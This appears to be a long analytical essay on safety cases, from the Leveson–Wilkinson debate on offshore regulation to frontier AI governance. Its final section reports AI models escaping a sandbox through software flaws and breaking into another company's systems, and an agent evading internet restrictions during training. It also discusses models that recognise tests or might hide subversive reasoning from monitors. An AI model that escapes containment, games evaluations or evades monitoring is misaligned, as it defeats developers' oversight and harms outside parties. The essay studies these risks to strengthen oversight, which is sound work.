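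Andrew Rae, then at the University of York, did something similar in the thread. He suggested that people were using "safety case" as shorthand for several different things, and listed six concerns, noting what each depended on (Rae, 2014). For example, he thought a purely goal-based approach might lead engineers to neglect good design, depending on which prescriptive rules accompanied it and whether the regulator could spot bad practice.

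### A paper against a regime

In the abstract of her 2011 paper, Leveson uses "safety case" only for an argument for why the system is safe, and says the paper examines "the use of safety cases and regulation in general". In 2014 she described it as a paper against using a safety case regulatory regime in the United States. Its conclusion is therefore about the regime, even though she defines a safety case as an argument.

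Les Chambers, an engineer in the thread, described writing the safety case for an environmental control system on an underground railway in Asia. Fifty people had worked on the project for three years. The rail authority had prescribed the engineering process, and the safety case explained what the team had planned, what it had done and where the evidence was. Chambers had also checked in the hazard log that the team had dealt with every hazard. Leveson replied that everybody writes a final report and that it "does not need a special name", so she doesn't seem to have been attacking the report itself.

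She thinks the important feature of a safety case regime is that the company chooses how to argue that its system is safe. She therefore excludes the American military standard for system safety, which requires applicants to follow specific procedures. In the strict sense, a regime is instead one in which the company needs a regulator to accept a document. A regulator with that power could still prescribe nearly everything the company does. Britain's offshore regime is in between, since the law specifies what a report must cover but the company mostly chooses its own controls.

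This also explains a dispute that is mostly about words. Leveson says that requiring a safety case is itself prescriptive, and Wilkinson replies that this is true only in a "narrow, academic sense". Both know that British law prescribes the document and leaves most of its content to the company.

Leveson's 2014 posts may no longer represent her view. She has since written about certification with John Thomas in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), and she answered quick-fire questions on system safety in *60 Secs with … Nancy Leveson*, in the October 2025 newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. However, the charges that other writers on safety cases have cited and answered are the ones she made in 2011.

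### Bias and proof

Leveson's first criticism in the 2014 summary of her paper is confirmation bias. The charge is credible if "safety case" means the safety argument, and Habli and colleagues accept it although they support the practice. Leveson also says that most of the published safety cases she has seen were incorrect, and she blames this bias. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies publish few real safety cases and nobody knows how closely those resemble the unpublished ones.

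Matthew Squair, an Australian engineer, suggests how an explicit argument could make the bias worse. Squair (2014) says he "yo-yoed" on the issue before deciding against safety cases, partly because of experiments on fault trees, which are diagrams that start with a failure and branch into its possible causes. In the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree for a car that wouldn't start. When the researchers left out whole branches, people hardly noticed, and gave the "other problems" branch only a little more weight than before. Squair sees no reason why Goal Structuring Notation would avoid this problem. The depot's first diagram would have been a good example, since nothing in its three boxes suggested that one about the gauge was missing.

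The experiments were about fault trees, so Squair is extrapolating. But somebody could easily test his claim by removing a branch from a safety argument and seeing whether reviewers notice.

Wilkinson agrees that the bias matters, and says it is why the British and Australian offshore regimes emphasize rigorous challenge by a regulator so much. He is answering an objection to the argument by pointing to the regime, which works if regulators correct the bias. Leveson disagrees with him on a point of psychology. She thinks reviewers have the same bias as the people who wrote the case, so they don't correct it.

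Outside review deals with any conflict of interest, because a regulator doesn't profit from selling petrol. But a regulator who reads the depot's diagram sees the same three boxes as everyone else, and may check only what they cover. Squair would trust safety cases more if they had to survive "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and more still if engineers had to argue that the system was unsafe.

Leveson prefers prescriptive regulation based on historical precedent. Chambers objected that no kind of regulation escapes confirmation bias, because the developer always provides the evidence and can be selective about the facts. Leveson answered that a company required to follow a specific process is not subject to this bias, because it doesn't select what to tell the regulator.

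She is right about some rules. If the depot must test its trip every month and report every result, its manager has little room for wishful thinking. But a rule that requires the manager to identify the hazards leaves nearly all the judgement to the manager, who can exercise it hopefully or sceptically. Leveson herself values the "rigorous hazard analysis" that many American industries require, which also relies heavily on judgement. Chambers adds that beautiful records of a review often have no bearing on whether the review was good.

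The other difficulty Leveson raises is providing evidence that something is safe. Wilkinson agrees, but says that prescriptive rules have exactly the same problem, since they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. A company that installs the required extinguishers hasn't shown that its platform is safe either, and the rules don't require it to.

So this charge doesn't favour either approach, but as Squair says, it does count against people who treat a safety argument as a proof. He would treat the claim that a system is safe as a scientific hypothesis until somebody has challenged it with independent methods and evidence.

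### Paper safety

Six months before her paper came out, Leveson testified to a Senate committee about offshore drilling. Her testimony, *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* (2011), describes unhealthy kinds of safety culture, including a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that the system is safe and little time making it safe. Her example is the Nimrod aircraft. She says that, according to the official report, safety cases did much to cause its loss.

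That summary is too broad, because Haddon-Cave thought a proper safety case would have prevented the accident. He complained that people had written a report without working out the argument, so the charge applies to the safety case report but not to the safety argument.

Nimrod is also poor evidence about safety case regimes, because no outside regulator had to accept its safety case report. Wilkinson calls it a "seriously flawed safety case model" and thinks Leveson relied on it too much. He is right if she is criticizing regimes like the North Sea's. But his objection doesn't answer criticism of every regime that requires acceptance. The Ladbroke Grove inquiry heard about auditors chasing paper trails on the British railways, where companies' safety cases had been accepted.

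A prescriptive system can produce paper safety too. Leveson seems to agree. Her slides on certification in general, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, list a "focus on compliance, not building in safety" among the reasons safety efforts often waste money. Ticking boxes on a government form does no more for the crew than drawing diagrams. The safety case report may be worse in one respect, because readers of a long, well-written argument can come to believe that somebody has thought the matter through.

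### Who wanted goal-setting rules

Leveson also suggests that industry favours the approach for its own reasons. Wilkinson quotes her as writing that American agencies became interested in performance-based regulation during the Reagan administration, often because of pressure from the companies being certified. By 2014, government employees, company lawyers and engineers were calling her about her paper. She reported that some of the companies promoting safety cases in America, mostly in industries without a good history of safety, wanted no government interference at all. They apparently hoped to escape existing procedures and "write anything they want" in a safety case.

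None of the three substitutions fits this charge very well. A company that wants fewer rules wants goal-setting ones, or none, and can conveniently offer a safety case report in exchange. These companies did not want a safety case regime in the strict sense, because a regulator's power to reject a report would be government interference.

Wilkinson replies that complying with Britain's offshore rules "was not a cheap and easy exercise", and that they came from Cullen's inquiry after the Piper Alpha disaster, not from companies wanting easier rules. The cost to the industry, more than £1 billion by the end of 1995, supports him. But his account and Leveson's can both be true, because his is about Britain's adoption of its regime and her telephone calls are about what American companies wanted in 2014.

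The charge is a useful warning about a bad bargain. Suppose the depot's trade association offers to write safety arguments if the government drops its rule about monthly trip tests. Unless a regulator can reject the arguments, the public would be trading an enforceable rule for a document. Tracy White, an engineer in the thread who deals with a regulator through safety cases, says anyone who thinks safety cases replace regulation doesn't understand their purpose. White expects most of the old rules to reappear as measures in the safety case, along with an explanation of why they are sufficient. That would be an improvement, but companies would have a reason to leave out the expensive measures, and someone would have to notice the omissions.

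### Accident rates

The charge that attracted the most attention was Leveson's claim, as quoted by Wilkinson, that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases and goal-setting rules have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson says that Leveson gives no source and that the published data, for example from the North Sea, don't support the claim.

The sentence is clearly about regimes or goal-setting rules, since a whole industry would hardly adopt the writing down of arguments by itself. But she doesn't say what the rates are higher than. If she means that offshore oil is more dangerous than, say, aviation, that may well be true without being anybody's fault, because governments tend to impose safety case regimes on dangerous industries.

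Suppose that 4 in every 10,000 workers in one industry die each year, and a new regime cuts this to 2. In a second industry, which has no regime, the figure has always been 0.5. The regime has halved the first industry's death rate, but that rate is still four times the second's. Comparing the two industries would therefore wrongly suggest that the regime makes work more dangerous.

She might instead mean that offshore work is more dangerous in countries with such a regime than in similar waters without one, or that it became more dangerous after the regime began. Either would be relevant evidence, but she would need figures. Wilkinson's data don't settle this either. The official British series he cites begins in the late 1990s, several years after the regime did, so it can't show whether the regime's introduction changed anything.

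Defenders make the same mistake in the other direction. Zotov writes that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea and have ceased since the regime was introduced. Even a long period without major accidents would be weak evidence that the regime prevented them, because such a period would be fairly likely without it and other things changed after Piper Alpha. Wilkinson, who supports the regime, makes neither this claim nor the opposite one.

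Another example is the newspaper article that started the thread, by the chairman of the US Chemical Safety Board. According to Ladkin, it said that Europe had a third as many chemical accidents as America. But Britain's original rules for chemical sites required a report and did not require its formal acceptance, so a low accident rate at those sites would not be evidence for requiring acceptance. Ladkin also doubted that identifying hazards was as well established in Europe as the chairman suggested.

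Leveson herself gave good reasons to distrust such comparisons. When a director of Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory said that foreign governments admired the country's record, she replied that Britain's excellent occupational safety predated safety cases by at least a century. Countries also have different industries, and richer ones often put dangerous plants in poorer ones. She called it "dicey at best" to attribute accident rates to a way of regulating. Her sentence from 2011 doesn't meet that standard, and her case would be stronger without it.

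### Could America run one?

Leveson's strongest objections are about regulators, so they concern the safety case regime.

She argues that nobody can be an expert on every kind of argument a company might submit, so regulators may accept arguments because they sound good. A European regulator once told her that systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail, so he relied on the companies' probability calculations. She asked how he could know whether the calculations were reasonable if he didn't understand the designs, and he had no answer. One conversation is weak evidence, but any regulator who accepts a safety case report needs an answer to that question.

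She also compares staffing levels. In Norway, about 100 people with master's degrees or the equivalent did audits and similar work for 105 offshore installations. Britain had roughly one inspector for each installation. In the United States, two agencies shared about 60 inspectors for some 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. At Norway's ratio, the United States would need more than 3,300. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because many American installations are small structures in shallow water that need much less attention than a large Norwegian platform, but the difference would still be very large after allowing for that.

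Norway doesn't fit Leveson's conclusion well, however. Its regulator consents to activities rather than accepting safety case reports, so the work of accepting reports can't explain its staffing. It more likely needs the staff to check companies that choose their own controls, as regulators generally do under goal-setting rules. Leveson's claim that prescriptive regulation needs fewer people is plausible for checking ladders and valves, but people still have to write the rules and keep them up to date, and one inspector for every 58 installations can't check much.

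Steinzor's objection also concerns the regime. As Cheng and colleagues summarise it, the approach relies on a country's regulatory culture. Copying the text of the British regulations doesn't give a country a regulator that companies expect to argue with them for months. Bertrand Ricque, a French engineer, made a similar point in the thread. He said that France had changed its rules after a disaster at a chemical plant but attitudes had stayed the same, and that safety engineers faced a choice between dismantling the plant and dismantling the town.

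Wilkinson complains that Leveson's paper gives too little attention to the importance of an effective regulator. If so, her 2014 summary corrected this, since two of its four main points are about regulators. Leveson, Wilkinson and Hopkins all think that a safety case regime is worth little without a competent regulator. Wilkinson notes that regulators in Britain and Australia seem to have had higher status and better salaries than those in America. Hopkins concludes that governments must pay for good regulators, while Leveson concludes that the United States never would.

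The disagreement is therefore mainly about American politics. Leveson's prediction was reasonable for a country with 60 inspectors, but it is not a reason for Britain to abandon its safety case regime, or for a rich country with a small offshore industry to avoid adopting one.

Hopkins's defence of the regime also has to meet the American demand for evidence that a new rule is worth its cost. One way to address this is to ask how effective the regime would have to be to justify its cost. Suppose it costs $300 million a year, and a $40 billion blowout happens on average once in 40 years. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the regime pays for itself if it cuts the risk by 30 per cent. But if the blowout costs $20 billion and happens once in 80 years, the expected loss is only $250 million a year, and the regime would cost more than it could save unless the lives and the coastline are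 worth the difference.

The figures are invented, but real calculations have the same problem, because nobody can estimate the frequency of such disasters to within a factor of two. The calculation also can't show whether a regime would achieve a 30 per cent reduction. It is most useful for identifying cases where the answer is obvious, such as an industry whose worst accident would cost less than complying with the regime's paperwork requirements.

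In August 2012 a corroded pipe failed and caused a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, then considered a draft report recommending that California adopt a safety case regime for its refineries. In January 2014 its three members voted two to one against adopting the draft as it stood. The chairman voted for it, and his newspaper article appeared about two weeks later.

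The vote was on whether a particular draft was ready, not on the merits of safety case regimes. Chevron's own specialists had recommended closer inspection of that kind of pipe years before the accident, so the company didn't need a new argument to discover the hazard. It needed someone who could insist on action. A regulator with the power to reject a report might have done that, but so might an inspector enforcing a simple rule that companies must check every section of such pipes. The Richmond accident is therefore good evidence for stronger enforcement, but weaker evidence for a safety case regime as the way to get it.

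### The remaining disagreement

Clarifying the terms resolves much of the dispute, but Leveson and her critics still disagree about how far prescriptive rules can go. Leveson cites SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record and doesn't use safety cases. Wilkinson replies that the Navy has only a few classes of submarine and that one organisation runs them all. Offshore, many companies run drilling rigs, fixed platforms and floating vessels, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. He thinks rulemaking could never have kept up with the technology.

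Both are probably right about their own examples. Rules based on precedent work well when there is a lot of relevant precedent, as there is for submarines and airliners. A new type of floating gas plant has little, so somebody has to work out from first principles what could go wrong. Rae similarly thinks an explicit safety argument may help where engineers have some freedom in how they apply the rules, because it makes them justify their choices, but is irrelevant where the rules dictate the design.

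The other disagreement is about who has to produce the evidence. Leveson says that advocates of the safety case approach should collect scientific evidence that it is better than the alternatives, and that they haven't. Sujan and colleagues cite her and Steinzor on the lack of evidence that it works as a tool for regulators. Wilkinson agrees that there have been few rigorous studies, but he thinks Leveson should have made more of a 2003 review, which found good support for the view that the regulations improved how companies identify hazards.

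Leveson's demand for evidence is fair to make of people who want the United States to change its system, because setting up the new regime would be expensive and the country would lose some rules that work. But the demand applies equally to anyone who wants Britain to give up its existing regime, since there is no good evidence that the alternative would be safer there either. An American and a British official could read the same studies, apply the same standard and both reasonably decide to keep their current systems.

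## The three senses in frontier AI

In October 2024, five researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Rules for these models were only beginning to appear at the time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls a safety case a report in the abstract and a structured argument in the summary. The inconsistency does little harm, because the researchers want both. The developer works out the argument and writes it down, somebody independent reviews it, and the result goes to whoever decides whether to release the model.

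The decision-maker could be a regulator or the company's own board, so a company could follow all the proposal's advice to developers without needing an outsider's permission. The proposal therefore does not call for a safety case regime. Under the proposal, governments should encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and should consider using them to check compliance if regulation comes.

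Safety cases appeal partly because they let developers choose methods that suit a particular system, in a field where detailed rules would soon be out of date. Wilkinson defends the offshore regime on similar grounds. But Buhl and colleagues also list reviewing safety cases as an unsolved problem, because neither developers nor regulators had the processes or staff to do it well. This lack of capacity was Leveson's main worry about the United States.

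### One chance in ten million

By 2024, four developers had published safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit the company to extra precautions when a model reaches one. A safety case covers one model in one setting, and it has to justify the thresholds as well as show that the model is below them. It is not enough for a company to show that it followed its own policy, because the policy may have missed a hazard, just as a signalling company can meet a specification that omits one.

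Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. They define unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of at least 1 in 10 million of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They then make an *inability argument*, which is that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried, because tests show that it is below all the capability limits experts have set. The tests leave room for a year of improvement in the tools and prompts used with the model, and for some further training. Once that room is used up, the developer has to write a new safety case.

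They offer this only as an illustration of the form, but the number shows how much the argument would have to carry. Nobody could measure so small a risk directly. Being 95 per cent confident of it from experience alone would take about 30 million years of use by comparable systems without such an event. The confidence has to come from the inability claim, and quite small doubts about that claim then exceed the limit. Suppose the reviewers are 99 per cent sure that the model can't help to cause a disaster of this size, and think that if they are wrong the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 a year. By their own estimate the risk is at least

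0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 a year,

which is a hundred times the limit.

### When the model is capable enough

Inability arguments also stop working once models gain the capability in question. Google DeepMind's argument that a system couldn't scheme, for example, would not hold for a system that could. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had escaped from an isolated environment by using an unknown software flaw. The models had then combined several more flaws to break into the systems of at least one other company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Nobody can now argue that models like these are unable to carry out a serious cyberattack.

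For systems like that, Buhl and colleagues suggested arguing either that the safeguards work or that the system won't use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe, though they said nobody yet knew how to do this reliably. By 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had promised something close to the second argument. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison published on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's commitment to an "affirmative case", in effect a safety argument, that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

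OpenAI's version relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others should prevent or limit the harm. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company depends mainly on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. For example, it trains frontier models with no live internet access. As a model gains wider access, the company depends more on the model's alignment, meaning its disposition to act as its developers intend.

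The fuel depot's alarm and trip worked on the same principle, so its safety case needed an extra claim that they would not fail together. A more capable model could likewise cause containment and monitoring to fail together, because it might be better at finding gaps in its containment and also harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes more difficult as capabilities rise, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. The company has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment. This is a good way to search for defeaters, but it can only find gaps that existing models can exploit.

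Outsiders are now testing some of these claims. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) whose staff will examine its safety work from inside the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the terms. Apollo, which is sending six people for four months, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would notice. It has divided the question into four claims:

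- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion.
- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Writing the claims down makes it easier to see that they aren't independent. The evidence for the third has to come partly from monitoring records, and if the fourth is false, those records might show no attempts even if there had been many. The second has a related weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Detectability plays the same role here as the level gauge did at the depot, so a reviewer with limited time should probably start there.

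### What a safety case for training would cover

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, shortly after an agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI had responded by pausing training of its most capable models. The statement covers reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts. OpenAI wants developers to have "structured safety documentation" before they continue any frontier training run of this kind. Ideally, the documentation would be good enough to be a safety case, which OpenAI defines as a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk.

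OpenAI uses "safety case" to mean an argument, and treats it as a standard that a document may or may not meet. It calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

The guidelines have three parts, on technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the technical guidelines, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, covers more of the operational ones. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists the headings.

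Hawkins distinguishes three kinds of safety argument. In the *risk argument*, every claim concerns something on the causal path to a hazard. *Confidence arguments* give reasons to believe the risk argument, and the *operational argument* covers what people have to do once the system is running. He thinks mixing the kinds produces long, rambling safety cases in which readers lose track of the risk.

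| OpenAI's guideline | What it could contribute to a safety argument |
|---|---|
| Improve the sandboxes by having models from frontier runs attack them | Risk: a model is less likely to reach outside systems |
| Pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time | Risk and operational: limits the harm, and says what staff must do |
| Penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks | Risk: models are less likely to learn to cheat |
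| Hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders | Confidence: training gives the model less reason to disguise its reasoning, so monitors can still use it |
| Track whether models recognise tests, and set levels that block the run | Confidence: the test results mean more |
| Keep agents' records in storage that nobody can alter | Confidence: investigators can trust the records |
| Record dissents, carry out audits, and count safety in managers' performance reviews | Confidence: somebody is more likely to find a flaw and report it |

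Under the guidelines, developers should also be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can undo its influence. Offshore safety has no close equivalent, because a faulty valve isn't used to design other equipment.

A developer could carry out every item in the table without having a safety case in OpenAI's own sense, which also requires explaining what harm the run might do, how the safeguards reduce it, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues likewise distinguished an argument about outcomes from a checklist of best practices. Feakins and colleagues also use "safety case" for a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

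### Objections to the guidelines

Mowshowitz thinks that full implementation would leave developers "miles ahead" of where they were in September, but that it wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He criticizes the argument, worrying about what he calls the "enumeration pattern", presumably because a list of known risks and matching safeguards gives little evidence about the risks nobody listed. OpenAI's headings include the completeness of the residual risks, but as with any list of hazards, it is more useful to ask how the team looked for missing ones.

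He also wants developers to treat an intention or attempt to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. Offshore regulators' experience supports him. They count gas leaks because disasters are too rare to show whether safety is improving. A model's attempts to escape its sandbox should be more common than successful escapes, and a developer that counted only successes would learn very little from a year with no escapes.

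Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects to the standard the argument has to meet. As he reads it, OpenAI assumes the training must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks a developer should train models this way only if it can guarantee that they won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that the difficulty of giving such a guarantee is the developer's problem.

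British offshore law doesn't demand a guarantee either. Its ALARP duty allows some risk to remain, but the company can't decide alone how much. Mowshowitz would accept some interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the possible damage and did so. He doesn't extend this to unlimited damage, which is the kind that safety cases for frontier AI mainly address.

### Who could refuse

Under the guidelines, the research lead or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist would review the safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident.

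Giving each reviewer a veto is better than requiring a majority. If each independently had an even chance of noticing a serious flaw, a flawed safety case would get past all three only 1 time in 8. In practice they would probably read the same document by the same team, and if it left the flaw out they could easily all miss it. The research lead seems to be both an owner of the safety case and one of its judges. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes aren't all held at one level of management.

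By November, OpenAI researchers could run a job in which a model acts as an agent only if they linked it to an approved safety case. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes this rule and Control Room, the system that tracks research jobs across the company. Each job gets an identification number when it starts, and each time it requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor decides to stop the job, Control Room rejects all its later requests, and the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every job stops.

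No offshore inspector can close a platform that quickly. But software like this can only check that a job is authorised, and somebody has to judge whether the safety case is sound and covers the job. OpenAI says its research jobs are decentralised and change frequently. If one safety case covers a whole family of jobs, small changes could take some of them outside its assumptions, as with the cooling pond, while the approval stays the same.

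The meaning of the term also seems to have changed. In September, a safety case was a standard that OpenAI hoped to reach. Six weeks later, every agentic research job needed one, and on 18 November OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. The term probably now covers documents that fall short of the September standard, as it did at some of the companies whose reports Kelly read, though OpenAI may instead have made very fast progress.

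An internal Safety Advisory Group is above the reviewers. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group advises and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, oversees the process. Not For Private Gain writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right to approve or halt releases. OpenAI's November post says only that the group may review decisions and that the committee may oversee them. Even a firm right to halt releases might not have prevented the damage in July, because those models caused it while they were still unreleased.

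This is closer to the self-approval of the large British air traffic providers than to offshore acceptance, though those providers also had a regulator auditing them.

### Assessors who can't refuse

The four outside assessors don't fill that gap. OpenAI says their work complements its safety cases, and it gives them access to models, training data, monitoring systems and some staff. In September, chief executive Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers consider the access granted much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages.

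If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx objects to this because employees tell an assessor what the assessor has missed. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen access over time.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect the conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way.

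These terms are more open than those of offshore assessment, which is private. But an unconvinced offshore assessor can keep a platform shut by withholding acceptance, while Apollo can only publish its doubts.

### Disclosure, audit and acceptance

Disclosure means a company must show something to the public or an official. In an audit, an outsider checks what the company did. Acceptance means the company must wait for the outsider's agreement before proceeding. Developers and governments have made a good deal of progress on disclosure and some on audit, but a safety case regime also requires acceptance.

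Most of the published documents concern either a company's policies or a particular model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), announced in May, is of the first kind. It explains how the company's practices fit emerging legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers models that the company has deployed externally, and covers internal deployment only in some cases, for the risk that models circumvent oversight. It is a safety framework in Buhl and colleagues' sense, so it can't be the safety case report for any one model.

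Documents of the second kind include the *system card*, which usually accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. Anthropic also writes risk reports, which its 2026 page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* makes a central part of its policy. Either could contain a safety argument or only list results. Neither creates an outside check, and the company can change the policy behind it. Semafor's February 2026 article *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the rewrite that gave risk reports this role also dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

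The model report in the EU's code comes closest to a safety case report. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, are expected to justify in detail why a model's risks are acceptable and to describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. The report should therefore contain an argument and its defeaters as well as test results. The company gives the report to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market, or in some cases shortly afterwards.

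The AI Office doesn't have to accept the report before the developer releases the model. Since August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the office, has been able to enforce the underlying duties in the AI Act by demanding information, evaluating a model, asking a company to restrict or withdraw it, and imposing fines. These powers are strong, but they resemble those of the American offshore regulator, which can also inspect and penalise a company that started work without its agreement. If the AI Office doesn't respond, a developer can still release its model, whereas a British platform operator has to wait for its regulator's acceptance.

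California's Act mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state can seek penalties from a developer that fails to meet these duties, but it has no power to approve the model.

The other American arrangement is a White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed in September 2026. The Associated Press described it that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord isn't a law and nobody can enforce it in court. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its outside assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

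| Arrangement | Who examines the safety reasoning | When | What they can do if it doesn't convince them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's guidelines | Its own research, safety and science leaders | Before a training run continues | Each can veto the run |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Four organisations that have agreements with OpenAI | During training and internal use | Publish their findings, subject to redactions |
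| EU law and code | The AI Office | At about the time of release | Investigate, then seek changes or withdrawal, and fine |
| California's Act | Anyone who reads the published documents | At release | The state can penalise breaches of the disclosure duties |
| White House accord | An external auditor | As each company arranges | Nothing with legal force |

Everyone in the table who can stop a run before it starts works for the company that wants to do the run. Hopkins lists five features of a working regime, and the most obviously missing one is a competent, independent regulator to whom the company must make its case.

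### Proposals for outside permission

The closest thing to a demand for acceptance in 2026 was a lawsuit in which Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until it had safeguards approved by a third party. Mowshowitz considers the request both serious and odd, and doesn't know whether the case has merit. If granted, the order would bind only OpenAI, which answered that it would rather work with states on policies for the whole industry.

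Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Common standards would give an assessor criteria for judging a safety argument. To decide whether to accept safety cases, the body would also need the power to reject them and a reason to use that power against the companies that set it up.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further around the end of November. According to InfoCom, they proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which the industry could raise as safety techniques improve. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a set threshold. The British offshore regulations also use the word "demonstrate", but they specify who decides whether the company has done so. OpenAI's proposal leaves open how the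 limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

A regulatory regime also needs a way to tell when a model has reached the threshold that requires a safety case. OpenAI suggests relying partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores over time, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. A regulator using those scores would depend on the company to say when a safety case was due.
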